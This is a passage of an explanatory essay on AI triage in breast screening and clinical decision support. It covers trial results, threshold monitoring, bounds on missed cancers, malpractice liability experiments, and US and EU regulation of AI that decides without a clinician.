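The Spanish trial AITIC went further and tested letting the model clear some examinations without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes its paired design, in which all 31,301 women's examinations went through two strategies in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the model cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

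Because both strategies judged the same women, differences between groups of women can't explain the result. But a paired design can't compare interval cancers properly. If one strategy finds a cancer, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have been diagnosed before the next screening under the other strategy.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 without AI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to pass the trial's non-inferiority test. About six more women without cancer were recalled for each additional cancer found.

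Clearing examinations can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the model's help. It was large enough to hide any loss among the examinations the model cleared. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, puts that loss at 11 cancers. In about ten of those, only one of the two radiologists in the standard strategy had noticed anything. A programme could in principle keep the gain and avoid the loss by having radiologists read every examination with AI, but would give up most of the time saved.

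The additional cancers and recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, neither cancer detection nor recall changed significantly. The American study used only tomosynthesis, with a version of the same software, so the type of image may explain its result at least as well as the use of a single reader.

The American figures also suggest that letting the software clear low-risk examinations could be more useful there than its advice to radiologists was. The software rated 61.3% of examinations as low risk. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of those women, about 1,280, and found eight cancers. If nobody had read these examinations, the overall recall rate would have dropped from 12.8% to about 7.6%, but the programme would have missed those eight cancers, out of 171. This would be worthwhile only if avoiding about 160 false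 recalls outweighs missing one cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for PRAIM. If radiologists had not read the examinations that the software tagged as normal, their reading workload would have been 56.7% lower. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

In September 2026, Vara obtained European certification for software to report clearly normal examinations in organised screening without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads all remaining examinations, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Each country's guidelines determine whether programmes may use the software this way.

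Vara presents PRAIM as the main evidence, but The Next Web points out that the study tested radiologists supported by AI. The calculation about unread examinations came afterwards and could include only the cancers that radiologists had found. AITIC directly tested using software to clear examinations, but the software was a competitor's, and its certificate does not cover that use.

### Setting and watching the threshold

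A model's operating point determines how many examinations it clears or flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (*Nature Cancer*) tested a model as an additional reader. At the sensitive setting that the centre used, the model sent 1,345 examinations (12.4%) to additional review, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. In a simulation with a stricter setting, the model sent 896 examinations and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers, so the other 449 reviews found one more.

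Kelly and colleagues used each NHS service's past cases to choose a separate operating point for that service, to allow for distribution shift between sites. In late 2023 they ran the system on live examinations at 12 London sites without showing its results to the readers.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's recall rate at first | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate at first | 3.8% | 5.3% |
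| Model's recall rate after adjustment | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate after adjustment | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the model's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. It was far above that at both services, so they raised the threshold after about two weeks. Only service 1 then met the target.

The model could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old records and the live deployment. Only the threshold was wrong, because it came from examinations around 2016. In the old records, the model had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective, and the share of women with cancer varied from week to week.

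A programme notices too many recalls within weeks but takes much longer to notice missed cancers. The live deployment included only 73 women with cancer in about two months, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 such women. A threshold that is too high could therefore do harm for a long time before the detection rate clearly showed a problem.

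Vara's certified product comes with a monitoring system called ATMON. Vara says it tracks each site's operating point, scanners, detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits. The company presents this partly as a way to meet the oversight requirements of the EU AI Act. Tracking the scanners is sensible because the system can detect a new machine on its first day, while the machine's effect on missed cancers may take months to appear. But as with any deferral rule, radiologists also need to read a random sample of the cleared examinations. Otherwise the programme finds missed cancers only when they cause symptoms or at the next screening.

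### What a run without missed cancers proves

Suppose a programme follows up 3,000 women whom the model cleared and finds that none of them had cancer. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of all cleared women have cancer, the chance of finding none among 3,000 is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

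Finding no cancers among 3,000 women is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per 1,000. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of women. It rises to 1.6 per 1,000 if one cancer is found among the 3,000, and to 2.1 per 1,000 if two are found.

If the model clears 60% of examinations, an upper bound of 1 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared examinations amounts to 0.6 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened. Screening finds only six to eight cancers per 1,000 women, so the programme could be missing up to about a tenth of the cancers it would otherwise find. Lowering the bound to 1 per 10,000 would require 30,000 cleared women with no cancers among them.

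Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, in *TRUST*. The bound is the cancer rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer cancers among n cleared women falls to a chosen level. They set that level at 1%, which gives a stricter, 99% bound. For no cancers among 3,000 women, the bound would be 1.5 per 1,000 instead of 1.0.

The calculation is valid only if each woman counts once. A mammogram usually has four images, and treating them as four independent results would make the bound look much tighter than it is. The programme must also fix the threshold before looking at the cases used for the bound. Shafie and colleagues chose the threshold on one-fifth of the cases and calculated the bound on the rest. When they used a model trained on American and Australian mammograms in Newfoundland, they chose a new threshold from local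 cases.

At its stricter setting, the model for the Newfoundland data cleared 19.7% of 4,797 examinations, or about 947. The reported upper bound on the cancer rate among the cleared women, 7.0 per 1,000, implies that one of them had cancer, an observed rate of about 1 per 1,000. The bound is as high as the rate at which ordinary screening finds cancer among all women. Cancer was more common in these data than in a normal programme, so the result is somewhat better than that comparison suggests. The main problem is that 947 women are too few to establish a tighter bound.

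The larger studies allow tighter bounds. The table applies the 95% version to the examinations that each model rated normal or low risk. The counts for AITIC are approximate.

| | Examinations | Cancers radiologists found | Per 1,000 | Upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 262,055 | 45 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AITIC | 19,900 | 11 at most | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| American study | 15,000 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

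These bounds count only cancers that radiologists found, so verification bias makes all three too low. The bias also makes them hard to compare, because radiologists recalled 8.5% of the low-risk women in the American study but only 1.2% of the women tagged as normal in PRAIM, and so had fewer chances to find cancers in PRAIM.

The "normal" tag may have made the German radiologists less watchful. Among examinations tagged as normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of the two readers used the software and 0.23 when neither did. The difference would fit automation bias, but it is only just statistically significant, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain it.

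A proper bound needs follow-up of the cleared women. A programme that screens 20,000 women a year and clears 60% of them would need two and a half years to accumulate 30,000 cleared examinations, and two or three more years to learn about the interval cancers. Vara updated its AI models three times in the 20 months of PRAIM, so a programme would probably be using a newer version by the time it had evidence that an earlier one was safe.

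## Who is allowed to decide and who is liable

Even if a hospital knows whether its model or its clinicians are right more often, it may not be free to let the more accurate one decide. Regulators limit what a model may decide without a clinician, and patients can sue the clinician who makes the final decision.

### How liability can distort a good decision

Suppose a model flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and 30 of these patients have cancer. Suppose also that missing a cancer is as bad as 20 needless follow-up scans. If the radiologist dismisses every flag, the 30 missed cancers are as bad as 600 needless scans. If the radiologist orders a follow-up scan for everyone, 970 of the scans are needless. Dismissing the flags is therefore better for these patients as a group.

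Suppose the radiologist also fears a lawsuit over each missed cancer and gives that fear the same weight as another 30 needless scans. To the radiologist, dismissing the flags is then as bad as 30 × 50, or 1,500, needless scans, so ordering scans for everyone becomes the safer choice, though it is still the worse one for patients. Needless scans seldom lead to lawsuits, so the radiologist has no similar fear of ordering them.

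### Mock juries and missed flags

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested whether dismissing a correct flag makes a lawsuit harder to defend. They presented more than 1,300 people with two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

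*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when a model had flagged what the radiologist missed, participants sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the model had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein also warns that missing something a model has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without a model.

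Some extra blame may be reasonable, because a flag is a reason to look again. That reason is weaker when more of the flags are false. In the thyroid example at the start, two of every three flags were false, so an endocrinologist who dismissed one was usually right. But jurors see only a case in which the flag was correct. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see an abnormality themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it.

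Telling participants the model's error rate lowered the share who sided against the radiologist. A hospital should therefore record how many of its model's flags are false at the operating point it uses. Clinicians can use this figure to help decide which flags to dismiss, and it could later help a jury judge that decision.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a case in which a model correctly flagged a patient's brain bleed but the radiologist did not see it. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

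| | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the model's output | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Radiologist read it first without the model, then again with it | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The gap is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 33. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same injury, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. The experiment can't show whether participants cared that the radiologist looked twice or that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the model's output. If they cared about the earlier opinion, a quick first reading might protect the radiologist just as well.

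In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. The order made little difference to the veterinary radiologists' accuracy, so the main drawback is probably the extra time.

Participants in these experiments judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides. Bettelheim notes that few legal precedents exist for AI in radiology. That may change quickly. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, but the first involving MRI came after only four.

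### When the model recommends unusual treatment

For treatment decisions, courts also consider the standard of care, which is what competent physicians would normally do. Some legal scholars feared that this would discourage physicians from following a model's advice to do something else, even when that would suit the patient better. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this idea on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts largely determine whether a physician was negligent.

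Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| Model recommended | Physician gave | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
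|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

US adults rated a physician about 0.4 points more reasonable when the dose matched the model's recommendation, whether or not the dose was standard. A physician who gave a nonstandard dose scored 5.16 when following the model's advice and 4.74 when going against it. German physicians' ratings showed the same pattern for the nonstandard dose, but German adults' ratings did not.

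Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily impede the use of AI. When the model recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. This finding is least certain for the 248 German physicians, whose ratings are compatible with a difference of up to 0.67 points in favor of accepting. That is almost as large as the 0.72-point difference in favor of accepting when the advice was standard.

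Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling the physician's decision reasonable even though the patient was harmed. The study didn't measure verdicts, and small differences in ratings may not change who wins a lawsuit. The story also presented the AI as the hospital's routine system, and physicians might get less protection when using a new product.

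### When the law penalises following the model

Other rules can make physicians use a model less. A 2024 US rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms, including algorithms they didn't develop. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how physicians and AI companies might respond. Their analysis does not cover malpractice.

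1. A company chooses how accurate its AI will be for each of two patient groups. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because less data about it exists.
2. For each patient, the physician has an opinion on which of two treatments is right and decides whether to consult the AI.
3. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, a physician who follows wrong advice for someone in that group incurs a liability cost.

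Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, the AI is right for 80% of disadvantaged patients, and a physician who follows a wrong AI recommendation loses 60 in liability. Following the AI is then worth 80 on average without liability and 68 with it (80 − 0.20 × 60). Without liability, the physician would consult the AI whenever their own opinion had less than an 80% chance of being right. Liability lowers that threshold to 68%. A physician who is 70% sure therefore doesn't consult the AI, and the patient misses a 10-point increase in the chance of getting the right treatment, although the liability rule is meant to protect such patients. The example leaves out the cost of using the AI and any payment the physician receives for using it.

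Higher liability can reverse the effect. As physicians use the AI less for disadvantaged patients, the company gains a reason to improve the AI's accuracy for them, and physicians then start using it again. Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups. The company may comply by lowering accuracy a lot for the advantaged group and raising it only a little for the disadvantaged group.

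These results follow from assumptions about costs and have not been tested against data on physicians' behaviour. The basic version also assumes that physicians know the AI's accuracy for each group, which is often unrealistic because, as Luan and colleagues note, many authorised AI devices reached the market with little or no published clinical evaluation. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but under an executive order, federal agencies are to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. If physicians therefore expect little liability, the model predicts slightly less use for disadvantaged patients and little pressure on companies to improve.

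### Who should pay for the model's mistakes

Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Contracts that give clinicians the final decision can also leave them with the legal risk. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

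In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AMA framework published in October also targets contract clauses on who covers a vendor's legal costs.

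The AMA's case is most convincing when a physician can't catch the mistake, as in its example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't verify. The case is weaker when the physician can easily see contrary evidence, as with the woman with myasthenia gravis.

Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions require physicians to check every output, a vendor could argue that anyone who missed an error had not used it properly. A shield that covered only physicians who follow the model's advice would worsen the incentive in the first example, because rejecting the advice would become even riskier by comparison. To avoid this, the law would also have to protect physicians who reasonably reject advice that turns out to be right.

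The AMA and the other parties all have an interest in the outcome. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What regulators allow

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which kinds. The software must meet four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out:

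1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or makes recommendations to them.
4. It enables them to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out an exemption for the thyroid tool and for every mammography system described earlier. The fourth allows software whose reasoning clinicians can't inspect but requires it to go through device regulation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and whether the clinician has to decide quickly. The same advice may therefore qualify for an exemption in a clinic but not in an emergency.

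The fourth condition depends on what the software is intended to make possible, not on how clinicians use it. A clinician can ignore the reasons the software gives, or be convinced by wrong ones, as lay people were by written explanations of skin images. The condition also fits awkwardly with models that are more accurate than the clinician, because the clinician's best policy can be to follow them every time.

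US law lets software make some clinical decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The decision is narrow, and a specialist will examine anyone the software refers, but a patient it wrongly clears will not be checked again until the next screening.

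The EU AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight (Aiersilan, 2026, *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*). Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override its output. The article does not require anyone to review each output, so it leaves room for products such as Vara's, which clears mammograms on its own. These duties will reportedly not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

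Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when the model's advice contained errors.

### Should a clinician always have the final say?

Aiersilan argues that physicians should keep final authority because they understand the patient's context, bear moral responsibility and can explain the options well enough for the patient to consent.

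The argument from context holds only if physicians know something the model doesn't and use it well. Emergency physicians did use information missing from the risk score for bleeding, but a simple rule based on that score was more accurate than they were. Aiersilan cites research in which physicians typically did better in ambiguous cases of uncommon disease, but in *RareLens* the model alone did far better than unaided physicians on rare diseases. Context is a good reason to collect what the physician knows, but a deferral rule or a formula can sometimes use that knowledge better than a physician with a veto.

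A party can be responsible for a decision without having the final say. A hospital or a developer could accept liability for a model's decisions, much as the AMA proposes when use of a product is mandatory. Aiersilan would instead hold the physician and the AI responsible as a single unit. But an AI system can't pay damages, so a court would still have to divide them among the physician, the hospital and the developer.

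Consent is the strongest of the three grounds, though it applies mainly to treatment. The two men with prostate cancer needed someone to talk with them about what each wanted. A patient's wishes do not affect whether a scan shows cancer, although a patient may reasonably want to know if only a model has read it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. Their argument holds only if clinicians are poor at catching errors, as they are on some tasks. Junior clinicians found only about one in six of GPT-4o's false statements. But the arbitrators in the British mammography study corrected most of the model's false recalls, although they also overruled the model on some women who had cancer.

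Aiersilan suggests making clinicians justify agreeing with a model as well as disagreeing with it. This would remove the imbalance in the thyroid case, where only the override required documentation. It would also take more time, which Toro-Tobon points out clinicians don't have.

Even if clinicians catch few of a model's errors, removing the clinicians is an improvement only if their wrong corrections do more harm than their right ones do good, or if another safeguard works better. Screening programmes can create such a safeguard by following up the women a model clears. A hospital that uses a language model for one-off diagnoses may never learn what happened to the patients, in which case a clinician who catches one error in six may be its only check.
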